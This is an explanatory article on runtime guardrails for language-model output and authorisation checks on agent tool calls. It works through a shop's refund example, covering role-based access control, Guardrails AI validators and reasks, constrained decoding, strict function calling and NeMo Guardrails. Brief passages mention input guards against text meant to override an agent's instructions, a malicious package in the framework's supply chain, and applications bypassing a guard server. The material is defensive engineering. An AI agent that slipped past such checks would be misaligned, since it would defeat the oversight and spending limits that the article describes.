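# Runtime guardrails on language-model output and authorisation checks on agent actions

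## Model text, structured output and proposed actions

A guardrail is software outside a language model that checks the model's input or output at run time and then lets the text through, changes it or blocks it. Authorisation, an older idea from computer security, means deciding whether a particular person or program may perform a particular action on a particular thing, such as reading a file or paying out money. Applications now often need both because companies connect language models to programs that carry out actions, so a bad output can cause an incorrect payment as well as incorrect text.

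A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In a chat window, a person reads the text and can work out what a clumsy answer means. Many applications instead pass the text to another program. For example, a shop might use a model to extract the order number and the fault from a customer's complaint, so that a database can store them. If a field should hold a number and the model writes "about two hundred", the program either stops or stores bad data.

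Developers ask for structured output, which is text in a fixed format that a program can read reliably. The usual format is JSON, a notation for named fields and their values. A schema formally describes which fields the output must have and the type and allowed range of each value.

### From text to action

A tool call is structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders as one thing a tool might handle, and describes the procedure in five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The model returns a tool call. The application's own code reads the call and runs the function. It then sends the result to the model in a second request, and the model produces a final answer or more calls. If a user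 asks about the weather in Paris, the first response contains only the name of a weather function and the argument "Paris". The application looks up the temperature, and the second response contains the sentence that the user reads.

The model produces a tool call but, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "never runs anything on its own". It receives the function's schema and, later, the result, but not the function's code. An action proposal is a tool call that the model has produced but no software has yet executed. The surrounding program can run the call, alter it, hold it for a person to review, or discard it.

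An agent here is a language model run in a loop of tool calls. The application executes each call and sends the result back to the model in a new request, repeating this as long as the model's responses end in tool calls. One customer message can lead to a series of proposed actions, with later proposals depending on the results of earlier ones.

The application normally runs the code for a tool call, but Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and a sandbox for running programs, on its own servers. These calls have usually finished before the application receives the response, so a developer can choose whether to enable such a tool but usually can't inspect each call before it runs. If a shop writes a function that pays refunds from its own accounts, the shop's code runs it and can check each call first.

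### A refund of 240

Take a shop whose support agent works on the authority of an employee. The shop's policy lets a clerk refund up to 100 and a supervisor up to 500, in the same currency. A customer writes that order A-1042 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the order, and the model emits this call, shown here without the identifier that a provider's format would add:

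```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-1042",
    "amount": 240
  }
}
```

Nobody has paid anything yet. Before the shop's software runs the function, three separate questions arise.

*Is the output well formed?* Suppose the schema requires a text value for the order and a positive number for the amount, and allows no other arguments. The call meets this schema. A call with "240 euros" in the amount field would fail, as would one without an order number, regardless of who the employee was.

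After checking the format, the shop checks whether the content is acceptable. Order A-1042 has to exist, the customer has to have paid at least 240 for it, and any message sent with the refund should contain no insults and no other customer's address. Output validation is the process of checking both the form and the content of generated output. Guardrail frameworks build it from validators, each of which runs a single test. If a test fails, the framework may use a reask, which returns the output to the model with the error message for another try. If the customer did pay 240 and the goods did arrive broken, the content passes.

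An authorisation check decides whether a principal, the person, service or agent on whose authority the request comes, may perform an action now. A call for 240 is refused if it is made on the authority of a clerk, who has a limit of 100, but allowed on the authority of a supervisor, even though the JSON is identical.

An action can also be permitted but wrong, such as a clerk's refund of 90, within the clerk's limit, on an order that cost 60. However, the permission check depends on the format being right, because a program cannot compare "240 euros" with a numerical limit until the text is converted to a number.

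Good tool design prevents some of these errors. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the developer can define a refund function with no parameters and let ordinary code supply the order number, so the model cannot write the wrong one. This helps make the content of the call correct, but it does not determine whether the employee behind the call is allowed to make the refund.

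Having a refund function in its list of tools does not authorise an agent to issue a refund. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), separates the availability of a tool, which means only that the agent can invoke it, from authorisation to use it. Authorisation must also still hold when the agent acts. The survey describes a queued message that was valid when the agent prepared it but is no longer valid when it is sent, because the contact has changed or someone has withdrawn approval. A refund that waits overnight could likewise become invalid if the supervisor who approved it changes jobs.

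### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication and authorisation often happen within the same second, but they check different things. Most of the definitions of authentication that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects from its security publications describe it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. NIST's *authorization* entry includes a definition that fits the refund closely, which is verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". A clerk who logs in with the right password and one-time code has proved who she is, but she is still not allowed to refund 240. As IEEE's *Authorization* explains, a user can prove their identity and still be refused because the policy does not give their account or role the permission.

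When an agent sends a request on someone's behalf, it is harder to tell who the requester is. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore "the unit of accountability". When the clerk pressed the refund button herself, she was plainly the principal. When an agent sends the request, the payment service may receive only the agent's own credentials, unless the software also passes on who the agent is working for. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents with their own credentials, which puts more agents between the clerk and the payment service.

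Zhou and Zhang define four terms for this. A principal's *authority* is all the resources it may reach and effects it may bring about, and a *permission* is one specific operation that a policy allows. A *grant* delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. In the shop, a supervisor with authority to refund up to 500 might grant the agent only refunds up to 200. The call for 240 would then need her approval, even though she could have made the payment herself. Permission for one operation also does not carry over to the next. An agent may be allowed to read a document without being allowed to send it to anyone, or to look up order A-1042 without being allowed to refund it.

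The supervisor's smaller grant is an application of least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines this as the principle that a system should restrict users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum access that their tasks require. An agent that only answers questions about delivery dates needs no refund function. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, the agent selects its own route to the goal, and different routes need different permissions. A complaint about a broken parcel might end in a refund, a replacement or a question to the courier. Whoever sets the permissions has to do so before knowing which route the agent will take, and permissions that cover every route exceed what any one route needs.

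### Roles

The shop's policy refers to clerks and supervisors, not to individual employees. This is role-based access control (RBAC), in which an organisation attaches permissions to roles and people get them only through the roles they hold. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the model in 1992. According to NIST's archived project page, *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, an American national standard followed in 2004 and was revised in 2012. The motive was largely administrative, because separate permission lists for every user cost a lot to maintain and invite mistakes. With roles, an administrator works out once what a job requires and then assigns people to it, so when a clerk becomes a supervisor, the shop changes only one assignment.

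Ordinary user groups resemble roles, but they usually also let an administrator give a permission directly to an individual. An archived FAQ, *Role Based Access Control*, calls this a "loophole" that makes it hard to control who can do what. RBAC closes it by connecting permissions only to roles. RBAC also has sessions, in which a user activates only some of her assigned roles. A supervisor answering ordinary complaints could work as a clerk, and an agent acting for her in that session would then have the clerk's limit of 100. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, stress that users have no discretion over access to the organisation's objects, so the clerk cannot lend her permissions to a colleague or raise her own limit because a customer is upset.

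The refund limits fit the basic scheme a little awkwardly. The standard's reference model consists of users, roles, permissions, operations and objects, whereas a ceiling of 100 is a condition on an argument of the operation. A shop can define small and large refunds as separate permissions, or it can use a policy language to write a rule that compares the amount with the role's limit. The second option is closer to attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on properties of the user, the object and the circumstances. NIST describes attribute-based control as potentially easy to set up but complex to manage, and lists research on combining it with roles.

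### Deciding and enforcing

Access-control designs commonly separate the component that decides whether to allow a request from the component that enforces the decision. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns a decision. According to NIST's *policy decision point* entry, one of its main functions is to reconcile conflicting policies. Suppose one shop rule lets supervisors refund up to 500 and another bars refunds on orders more than 90 days old. If order A-1042 is four months old and a supervisor initiated the call, the rules conflict, and the decision point needs another rule to determine which prevails.

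The policy enforcement point intercepts the request and enforces the decision. Under one NIST definition of *policy enforcement point*, it responds to a subject's request for a protected object and leaves the decision to the decision point. For the refund, the enforcement point would hold the action proposal, send the decision point the principal, action, order and amount, and run the function only if the decision point gave permission. Because the decision point is separate, the shop can raise the clerk's limit to 150 in one place without changing the agent.

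A correct denial has no effect if the agent can also reach the payment service through an unguarded general-purpose tool. Security engineers call the remedy complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every protected operation. Zhou and Zhang note that this too is harder with agents, since a single action can have effects across several tools, other agents and outside services, and checking only the opening call can miss some of them.

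### Kinds of evidence

Documentation and system designs show how developers meant the software to work and are the best source on the order of its steps, but they cannot show how often it fails. An accuracy test runs a check on examples with known answers and counts the errors. The result holds only for similar examples, so a shop cannot use a high score for spotting insults to judge how well a check enforces refund limits. A controlled experiment changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) took existing collections of database questions, defined four roles for each database, and used a deterministic program to work out whether each role's permissions sufficed for each question. This design can show whether a model's answers follow the role, at least for the models and policies tested. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*,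 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluations of final answers alone can miss failures, because an agent can give the customer a correct answer after a tool call it should not have made. Of the 71 works in their survey, 17 were preprints without peer review. In the survey's tables, these cluster in runtime enforcement and neighbouring topics, where Wang and colleagues advise readers to discount the conclusions more heavily.

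## How Guardrails AI validates and repairs output

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python framework that runs validators on a language model's input and output. The company that maintains it has the same name. In the shop, the framework could check the arguments of the refund call and the message to the customer before the shop's code acts on either.

### From RAIL to installable validators

In *Trust, but Verify*, Shreya Rajpal (2023), co-founder and chief executive of Guardrails AI, dated the framework to the beginning of that year. Developers then controlled models mainly through prompts. A prompt can't test whether the answer follows the rules it contains, and Rajpal described prompts that stopped working after a provider changed the underlying model. As a remedy, she quoted a proposal by Alex Graveley, the creator of GitHub Copilot, to check each output against constraints and ask the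 model again (a "reask") when it breaks one.

Developers could write those constraints in RAIL, short for Reliable AI Markup Language, which is a dialect of the tag-based notation XML. Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL* lists what a RAIL file declares: the structure of the output, the type of each field, the quality criteria for each field and the corrective action if a value fails. The refund might look like this:

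```xml
<output>
  <string name="order_id" />
  <float name="amount" format="min-val: 0" on-fail-min-val="reask" />
</output>
```

The amount has a minimum of zero, and a lower value triggers a reask. The framework also copies this description into the prompt, without the corrective actions, so that the model receives the required structure. Unless the developer has set `strict` to true, the framework raises no error for an unsupported type or criterion. It treats an unsupported type as text and runs no quality checks on the field.

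In September 2023 Guardrails AI (2023) added native support for Pydantic, a Python library for declaring a record's fields and types as a class. Developers could then keep the schema and its validators in ordinary Python code. Guardrails AI added streaming and input validation in December (Rajpal, 2023, *Announcing Guardrails AI 0.3.0*). In February 2024 Guardrails AI (2024) launched the Guardrails Hub, a catalogue for sharing and installing validators, and reported more than 10,000 downloads of the framework a month.

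The latest documented version of Guardrails AI is 0.11.0, released in 2026. According to the company's *Migrating to 0.11.0*, validators are now ordinary packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and developers no longer need an account key to install them. The company set August 6, 2026 as the final cutoff date for the Hub's old private registry and for the company-run servers that hosted some validators' machine-learning models. Teams that relied on those servers have to run the models on their own machines or host an endpoint for them.

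Installing a guardrail also means trusting its supply chain. *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that an attacker published a malicious version of the framework, 0.10.1, on PyPI on May 11, 2026. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 were unaffected. The entry advises anyone who installed 0.10.1 to replace every credential accessible from that machine. In the shop, those could include the keys to the payment service.

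### Support for tool calls

The framework uses tool calls mainly to get structured data. The project's package page, Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai*, describes two methods. If a model supports function calling, the framework requests the data as a function call. For other models, it adds the schema to the prompt. A release note by Guardrails AI (2024) also shows jsonformer, a formatter that uses constrained decoding, used with a small open model.

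In the function-calling method, the "tool" may be only a description of the wanted output, with no function behind it. *Guards*, the reference page for Guardrails AI's main class, lists a method that adds such a tool to a request. It also lists methods for calling a model, parsing text and validating text, but none that runs a tool or decides who may use it. The shop could still have the framework validate the arguments of `issue_refund` as text, but its own code would then have to decide whether the refund was permitted and make the payment.

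### One call, step by step

The developer uses an object called the Guard, which wraps the model call, runs the validators and keeps a history. Guardrails AI's *The Guard* describes two ways to use it. The developer can give the Guard a model name and messages, and the Guard calls the model itself. Or the application can call the model and pass the finished text to the Guard's `parse` method. The second way suits the refund, because the shop's agent already has the tool call.

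Guardrails AI documents the following steps for versions 0.4 and 0.5, and notes that later versions can change them. The framework runs quick checks first so that it doesn't run a slow validator on output that has already failed one.

The framework parses output in three stages. It extracts the JSON from any surrounding text, removes fields that aren't in the schema, and converts values to the declared types where it can. For example, it converts an amount given as the string `"240"` to the number 240.

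These conversions avoid retries, but they can also hide a mistake. Suppose the model adds an argument giving the currency as US dollars, but the shop's schema has no currency field. Pruning removes the argument before the schema check, so the call passes and the shop pays 240 in its own currency.

The framework next compares the result with the schema. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, it stops before running any validators and prepares a reask for the whole structure. An amount of "240 euros" should fail this check, because simple type conversion can't turn it into a number.

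Output that matches the schema goes to the validators. In nested data they start with the innermost fields and then test the objects that contain them. Each validator is a small class with a `validate` method, which receives the value and a dictionary of metadata from the caller. In outline, a validator for the refund amount could be:

```python
class WithinAmountPaid(Validator):
    def validate(self, value, metadata):
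        paid = metadata["paid"]
        if value <= paid:
            return PassResult()
        return FailResult(
            error_message=f"Refund {value} exceeds the {paid} paid."
        )
```

A `PassResult` lets the value through. A `FailResult` carries an error message and, if the validator's author supplied one, a replacement value. After a `FailResult`, the framework applies the `on_fail` action that the developer chose for that validator.

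The application gets back the model's raw output, the output after validation and a flag that shows whether validation passed. If the Guard has used up its reasks, the result also contains the reask it would have sent next.

Guardrails AI's *History & Logs* explains that each use of the Guard creates a call record, with one iteration for the initial attempt and one for each reask. An iteration holds the raw text, the parsed text, every validator's result and the token count, which Guardrails AI says is available only for OpenAI models. If a customer disputed the refund, a manager could see from this record that the model first wrote "240 euros" and corrected it on the second attempt. The Guard can cap its history, so a shop that needs an audit trail should copy the records elsewhere.

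### What happens when a validator fails

Developers set an `on_fail` action for each validator. Suppose the agent drafts a message to go with the refund, and the model writes "damn you!" Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* uses this output as an example, with a toy validator that searches for two swear words. When the validator finds one, it returns an error message and a replacement text with the swear words deleted. The streaming column is based on the list in Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*.

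| Action | What the application gets for "damn you!" | Works with streaming |
|---|---|---|
| `noop` | "damn you!", unchanged; the log records the failure | Yes |
| `exception` | An error instead of text | Yes |
| `fix` | "you!" | No |
| `filter` | An empty response; in structured output, everything except the failing field | No |
| `refrain` | No output, only Python's empty value `None` | No |
| `reask` | A new answer from the model, which has received the error message | No |
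| `fix_reask` | "you!", because the repaired text passes a second validation; had it failed, a reask | No |
| `custom` | Whatever the developer's own function returns | Not listed |

The default on-fail action is `noop`. If a developer installs a validator without choosing an action, Guardrails AI logs the failure but the failing text still reaches the customer. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* gives the example of a sentence containing a name and an email address. Under `noop`, the text comes back unchanged and the flag for passing is false. Under `fix`, placeholders replace the name and address, and the flag is true even though the original text failed.

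A reask depends on a useful error message. In the documentation, the toy validator's message quotes "damn you!" as the toxic text, but the printed code deletes the swear words before composing the message, so running it would produce a message that quotes only "you!". The message would still list the banned words, and the reask prompt also contains the failed response, so the model could work out what to correct.

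The `fix` action works only with validators that supply a replacement value, and not all do. The `custom` action passes the failing value and the `FailResult` to the developer's function. In the shop, that function could queue the message for an employee to rewrite.

Repairing a proposed action is riskier than repairing a message. Suppose an agent proposes a refund of 240, and a validator limits refunds to 100 and supplies 100 as the replacement value. `fix` turns the proposal into a well-formed call for 100, so the customer gets less than half the money back. A reask can have the same result, since a model told "the maximum is 100" may write 100. `filter` removes the amount from the call. Because the schema check has already run, the application can receive "validated" arguments that lack a required field.

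For an action such as the refund, `exception` is usually the safer choice, because the application has to handle the failure before anything runs. Guardrails AI gives similar advice for complex applications, because exceptions let a developer handle different failures differently. For example, the application could ask the customer for a missing order number, but send a refund request above the purchase price to a supervisor.

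Several validators can fail on the same field. When they run concurrently, Guardrails AI gives priority to `exception`, which raises the error at once, followed by `filter` and `refrain`, then `reask`, then `fix`. If the profanity check on the message uses `refrain` and a length check uses `reask`, a message that fails both comes back empty, and the length failure doesn't trigger a new attempt. When validators run one after another, Guardrails AI applies their actions in the order the schema lists the validators.

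### Streaming

Many chat applications stream an answer, displaying it while the model is still writing. A validator can't judge half a word, so Guardrails AI collects the text into chunks, which are about a sentence long by default. The right chunk size depends on the test. For example, one sentence is enough to look for personal data, while a politeness check may need more text to deal with sarcasm (Guardrails AI, 2024).

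The documentation limits streaming to `noop` and `exception`. Excluding actions that change or withdraw text makes sense, because the customer may already have read it. However, Chen's (2024) blog post, *Handling fix results for streaming*, described how the company was adapting `fix` to its new streaming design. This conflicts with the documentation, so a developer who wants to use `fix` with streaming should test the installed version. Streaming matters only for the message, since the shop can't run a refund call until it has the complete arguments.

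### Rules, classifiers and second models

A validator can use any method to check output. PyPI lists 76 projects from the company, most of them validators, and they differ greatly in what they need to run.

*Rules* are ordinary code. One package tests whether a number lies between a minimum and a maximum, another whether text matches a pattern, and another whether a string is in a list of choices. Rules are fast and always return the same answer for the same input, but they test exactly the condition the programmer wrote, which may be narrower than the one intended.

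*Trained classifiers* are models trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. The company's package page shows a toxicity validator with a threshold of 0.5, applied sentence by sentence. The validator passes a proverb about apples and doctors and flags "Shut the hell up!" Raising the threshold makes a classifier flag fewer harmless sentences but miss more toxic ones, so the right threshold depends on the application. Measured error rates matter more for a classifier than for a range check.

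*A second model* can check for problems that rules and small classifiers miss. One package prompts a language model to assess whether its earlier response was relevant to the question, and another uses a language model to rate text in seven categories of toxicity. Every check then requires an extra model call, and the result can vary between runs. Rajpal reported that she ran the same experiment five times with a language model as evaluator, with its randomness setting at zero, and got different benchmark numbers each time. She didn't say how large the differences were. She preferred smaller classifiers where they could do the job.

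Rajpal advised checking output against an external system instead where possible. For example, running a generated database query in a sandbox with a copy of the database can return the actual error. She reported that including such errors in reasks substantially improved the queries, but she gave no figure. For the refund, the shop's order database can show whether order A-1042 exists and what the customer paid, more reliably than a language model could.

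### Input guards, metadata and server mode

The same validators can also check the model's input. A developer attaches a validator to `"messages"` instead of `"output"`, or to a single field such as the refund amount. In Guardrails AI's example, a user's message contains an email address, and the validator for personal data raises an exception that the application catches. A shop might use an input guard to keep card numbers out of a provider's logs, or to detect text meant to override the agent's instructions.

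The `use` method attaches validators. According to Guardrails AI, a second call to `use` for the same target overwrites the validators from the first. A developer who attaches a profanity check to the output and later adds a check for personal data in a separate call ends up with only the check for personal data. To get both, the developer has to pass them in one call.

An application uses metadata to give validators facts that aren't in the output. The validator sketched above needs the amount paid, so the shop looks up the order and passes `{"paid": 240}` when it calls the Guard. A check on whether an answer matches the shop's help articles would need the text of those articles. A caller could also pass an employee's role, but the check would then depend on the caller supplying the correct role.

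A developer can also run the framework as a separate server that applications reach over the network. The package page shows an application that still uses OpenAI's client library but sends the library's requests to this server. The server applies the named guard and returns the completion. Several applications can then share one set of validators, which the shop can update in one place. The server protects only the traffic that goes through it. An application that still has the provider's key and address can bypass the guard, which is the complete-mediation problem again.

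### The arithmetic of reasks

If each attempt passes validation with probability 0.8, independently of the others, then two reasks allow three attempts and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. With probability *p* per attempt and *n* reasks, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1). When the Guard makes the model call, it allows one reask by default, which gives a chance of 0.96 in this example.

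Real attempts are seldom independent. The request stays the same, so whatever made it hard on the first attempt also makes it hard on the second. In an extreme case, 80 per cent of requests always pass and 20 per cent never can, perhaps because the customer never gave an order number. The first-attempt pass rate is again 0.8, but two reasks do not raise it.

In a milder mixture, half the requests always pass and the other half pass with probability 0.6 on each attempt. The average first-attempt pass rate is still 0.8, but after two reasks the overall pass rate is 0.968. That leaves 32 failures per thousand requests, compared with 8 if every request passed with probability 0.8 on each attempt. Any such variation in difficulty lowers the pass rate after retries, so a developer who measures only the average first-attempt pass rate will overestimate how much retries help.

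The error message can instead make a reask more likely to pass. If the model wrote "240 euros" and is then told that the field takes a number, its second attempt should be better. If the chance of a pass rose to 0.9 on each reask, the overall chance would be 0.998. Whether a reask helps therefore depends on the kind of failure. A model can easily correct a formatting error from the message, but not a missing fact, which it may invent to fill a required field.

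Reasks take time and tokens. If each attempt has a 0.8 chance of passing validation and up to two reasks are allowed, the average request needs 1.24 model calls. At two seconds per call, the average wait is about two and a half seconds, but one request in 25 needs all three calls and takes six seconds. Suppose the original prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer 100, and each reask repeats the prompt with the failed answer and a 50-token error message. Average use per request then rises to 1,276 input tokens and 124 output tokens. If a second model validates every attempt, a request can take up to six model calls.

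The developer can reduce the output by having the language model regenerate only the failing fields. With a Pydantic model, however, the default is to regenerate the whole structure, so the language model may change an order number that was already correct.

A reask differs from a retry after a network error. Guardrails AI lists automatic retries after timeouts and similar faults, with pauses of up to 60 seconds, but it also describes those retries as discontinued with version 0.5.0. An application that needs them should implement its own.

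### What "validated" means

An output passes if it satisfies the tests the developer declared, as someone coded them. The toy profanity validator searches for lower-case "damn", so "Damn you!" passes. A better validator would catch that, but a pass would still mean only that the text fell outside that validator's definition of toxic language.

The same holds for more sophisticated tests. According to the write-up of Rajpal's talk, a check that compares an answer with the help articles can't correct an article that is wrong, and a database query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. Guardrails AI's own demonstration of `reask` includes an example in which the prompt asks for a made-up person and email address, and the validator forbids personal data. After one reask, the validated output has placeholders instead of a name and email address, so it contains no personal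 data but doesn't provide the made-up person the prompt asked for.

The field name `validated_output` can also mislead. Under `noop`, the field holds text even when that text failed validation, and Guardrails AI warns that the contents may be invalid whenever the flag `validation_passed` is false. A `noop` validator does not protect an application that reads the text without checking the flag.

For order A-1042, these tests would return the same result whether a clerk or a supervisor was behind the request.

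## Constrained decoding, dialogue rails and safety classifiers

Guardrails AI tests text that the model has already generated. Constrained decoding works during generation, blocking every token that would break the schema. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, controls the course of a whole conversation. Safety classifiers are models that classify whether a message is harmful or breaks a written policy. A developer can use any of these three alongside validators.

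### One token at a time

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. *XGrammar* (2024), a paper on an engine for structured output, describes how the softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities and a sampler picks a token. Without a constraint, the sampler can pick any token, including a curly brace in the middle of a number.

Constrained decoding puts a filter between the scores and the sampler:

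1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar or an automaton, which determines what may follow any valid beginning.
2. At each step, the engine uses the current state to find the tokens that may come next.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It renormalises, which means scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.
5. The sampler picks a token, the engine updates its state, and the process returns to step 2 until the output is complete.

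*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) expresses the filter as a mask, a list with 0 for each allowed token and minus infinity for every other token. The engine adds the mask to the logits before the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score. Because *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, blocked tokens get a probability of zero. The new probability of an allowed token *v* is *p*(*v*) / *S*, where *p*(*v*) is its original probability and *S* is the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens. Since each is divided by the same *S*, the ratios between the probabilities of allowed tokens stay the same.

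Suppose the refund schema requires a text value for `order_id`, then a positive number for `amount`, and nothing else. Suppose also that the model has written `{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": ` and, to keep the example simple, that only five tokens have a nonzero probability of coming next.

| Next token | Probability before | Allowed? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.45 | No | 0 |
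| `240` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `24` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `about` | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| `-` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The most likely token was the quotation mark, which might have begun `"240 euros"`. The mask removes the quotation mark because a number can't start with one, and removes the minus sign because the amount must be positive. The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.40, so the probability of `240` rises from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

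If the sampler picks `240`, the engine moves to a state inside a number, where more digits, a decimal point and the closing brace are all valid. It blocks " euros", and it blocks a comma because the schema has no third field. But it allows another `0`, because a refund of 2,400 also fits the schema.

### Automata, grammars and their cost

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) defines a finite automaton as a set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of states in which the output may end, and a function that gives the next state for each state and symbol. An automaton is enough for the refund call, which has two fields in a fixed order.

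An automaton can't track brackets nested to an arbitrary depth, because it has a fixed number of states. A context-free grammar can describe such nesting, and the program that applies it keeps a stack of the brackets still open. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives this as a reason for choosing grammars. The shop would need a grammar if a returned set could contain smaller sets, and those could contain others.

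Grammars describe characters, but models write tokens, and a token can contain several characters or only part of one. For example, one token can contain both the quotation mark that ends the order number and the comma after it, while another can contain a single byte of the euro sign. The engine therefore has to test whether whole tokens fit the grammar, across a large vocabulary, at every step.

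Engines can save time by calculating in advance which tokens are valid in each state of an automaton, then looking them up during generation. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that heavy preparation becomes impractical when the grammar changes often. In 2024, OpenAI reported that a typical schema took under ten seconds to process on first use, and a complex one up to a minute. Its current function-calling guide lists this delay only for fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples. A shop that writes a new schema for every customer has more reason to measure the delay than one that reuses a single refund schema.

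### What the mask guarantees

If the engine works exactly, every completed output conforms to the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the guarantee to conformity, because the mask doesn't ensure that the output ever finishes or that its meaning is correct. It measures how much choice a mask leaves by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A fixed string scores zero, and the step in the table above, with two allowed tokens, scores one bit. In a refund call, the model has almost no choice over the field names but a great deal over the order number and the amount.

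As with a reask, the model may invent a missing fact to fill a required field. If a customer gives no order number, the mask stops the model from explaining the problem instead of writing JSON, so it has to put something in `order_id`. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that a model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values then. The shop could let the field hold `null`, JSON's marker for no value, and have its code prompt the customer for the number.

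OpenAI lets developers write their own, more elaborate grammar for a tool that takes free text instead of JSON. It warns that a model can then produce very long or repetitive text that satisfies the grammar but has the wrong meaning. It recommends simpler grammars and clearer instructions, because the mask removes invalid tokens but doesn't make the model better at choosing among the valid ones.

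### Strict function calling

Model providers offer constrained decoding for tool calls under the name strict mode. A developer turns it on in the definition of the function:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500}
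    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The pattern requires an A, a hyphen and four digits. The amount must be above zero and no more than 500, the highest limit of any employee at the shop. OpenAI supports these restrictions on its standard models but not on fine-tuned ones. A shop using a fine-tuned model would have to check the pattern and the range in its own code.

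According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, in strict mode the function name will be one the developer supplied and the arguments will follow the schema. Its example is a booking function that needs a number of passengers. Strict mode makes the model write the number 2, where it might otherwise write "two" or "2" as text, which could crash the function.

Strict mode goes further than OpenAI's 2023 JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not the right fields. OpenAI also trained its models to follow schemas better. With training alone, one 2024 model scored 93 per cent on OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, and adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100 per cent.

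Developers can lose the guarantee without noticing. OpenAI requires a strict schema to forbid extra fields and mark every field as required, though optional fields can allow `null`. If a developer leaves out the `strict` setting, the newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema. If it can't, it falls back to ordinary function calling, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the response. The older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off by default. Setting `strict: true` is safer because OpenAI then rejects an unsuitable schema with an error.

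Even with strict mode on, the model can refuse a request for safety reasons or reach its token limit partway through the JSON. The application has to check for both before it reads the arguments. Strict mode also doesn't force the model to call the function. It constrains the arguments only if the model makes a call, according to *Strict tool calling* in the documentation for mistral.rs, an open-source program for running models.

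The values can still be wrong. If the model swaps two digits and writes A-1024, the order number matches the pattern and the refund may go to a stranger. An amount of 420 passes as easily as 240. A related paper, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), acknowledges that someone could use the technique to produce valid but malicious tool calls.

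If the shop enforced its refund limits through constrained decoding, by setting the maximum to 100 whenever a clerk is behind the request, the mask would change the amount of an over-limit refund, whereas an authorisation check would refuse the request. In the five-token example, the engine would block `240`, leaving `24` as the only allowed token, with a probability of 1. At the next step it would block a further `0`, since that would bring the amount back to 240. The call would end as a valid refund of 24, a tenth of what the shop owes the customer. A real vocabulary offers more alternatives, such as `100`, but the mask would still change the amount, as the `fix` action can.

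The shop would do better to remove the refund function from sessions where nobody may use it. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting does this by limiting a request to some of the listed tools. That works for an agent that never pays refunds, but it can't distinguish a refund of 90 from one of 240.

### Colang and the course of a conversation

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented a toolkit in which developers write rules for a whole conversation, which can take many turns, whereas a schema describes a single output. The toolkit's runtime sits between the user and the language model. NVIDIA calls the rules "rails" and provides a language for writing them, Colang, which now has versions 1.0 and 2.x.

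A Colang 1.0 file for the shop could contain:

```text
define user request refund
  "My order arrived broken and I want my money back"
  "Can I return this and get a refund?"
  "Please refund order A-1042"

define flow refund
  user request refund
  $order_found = execute find_order
  if $order_found
    execute issue_refund
    bot confirm refund
  else
    bot ask for order number
```

The first block defines a canonical form, a short phrase that stands for the meaning of a message, and gives three examples. The second block defines a flow, which fixes the steps that follow. The word `execute` runs an action, a Python function the developer has written.

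The runtime handles a message in three stages. First, it searches for similar examples and puts them in a prompt, and the language model answers with a canonical form. Second, the runtime takes the next step from the flow that matches this form, or from the language model if no flow matches. Third, the language model writes the reply for that step. One customer message can therefore require several model calls.

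Older chatbot software classified messages into a fixed list of intents. Here the language model generates the canonical form, so it can produce a phrase the developer never defined. Rebedea and colleagues found that some models varied their phrasing a lot, and suggested accepting close matches as well as exact ones. They also advised giving at least three examples for each form.

A dialogue rail is less certain to run than its code suggests, because the flow starts only if a language model first recognises the request. A customer who writes "this vase is in nine pieces, what now?" may not trigger it. Once the flow starts, its steps run as written. Rebedea and colleagues advised against using the toolkit alone where safety is at stake, and recommended combining it with the safety training that model developers provide.

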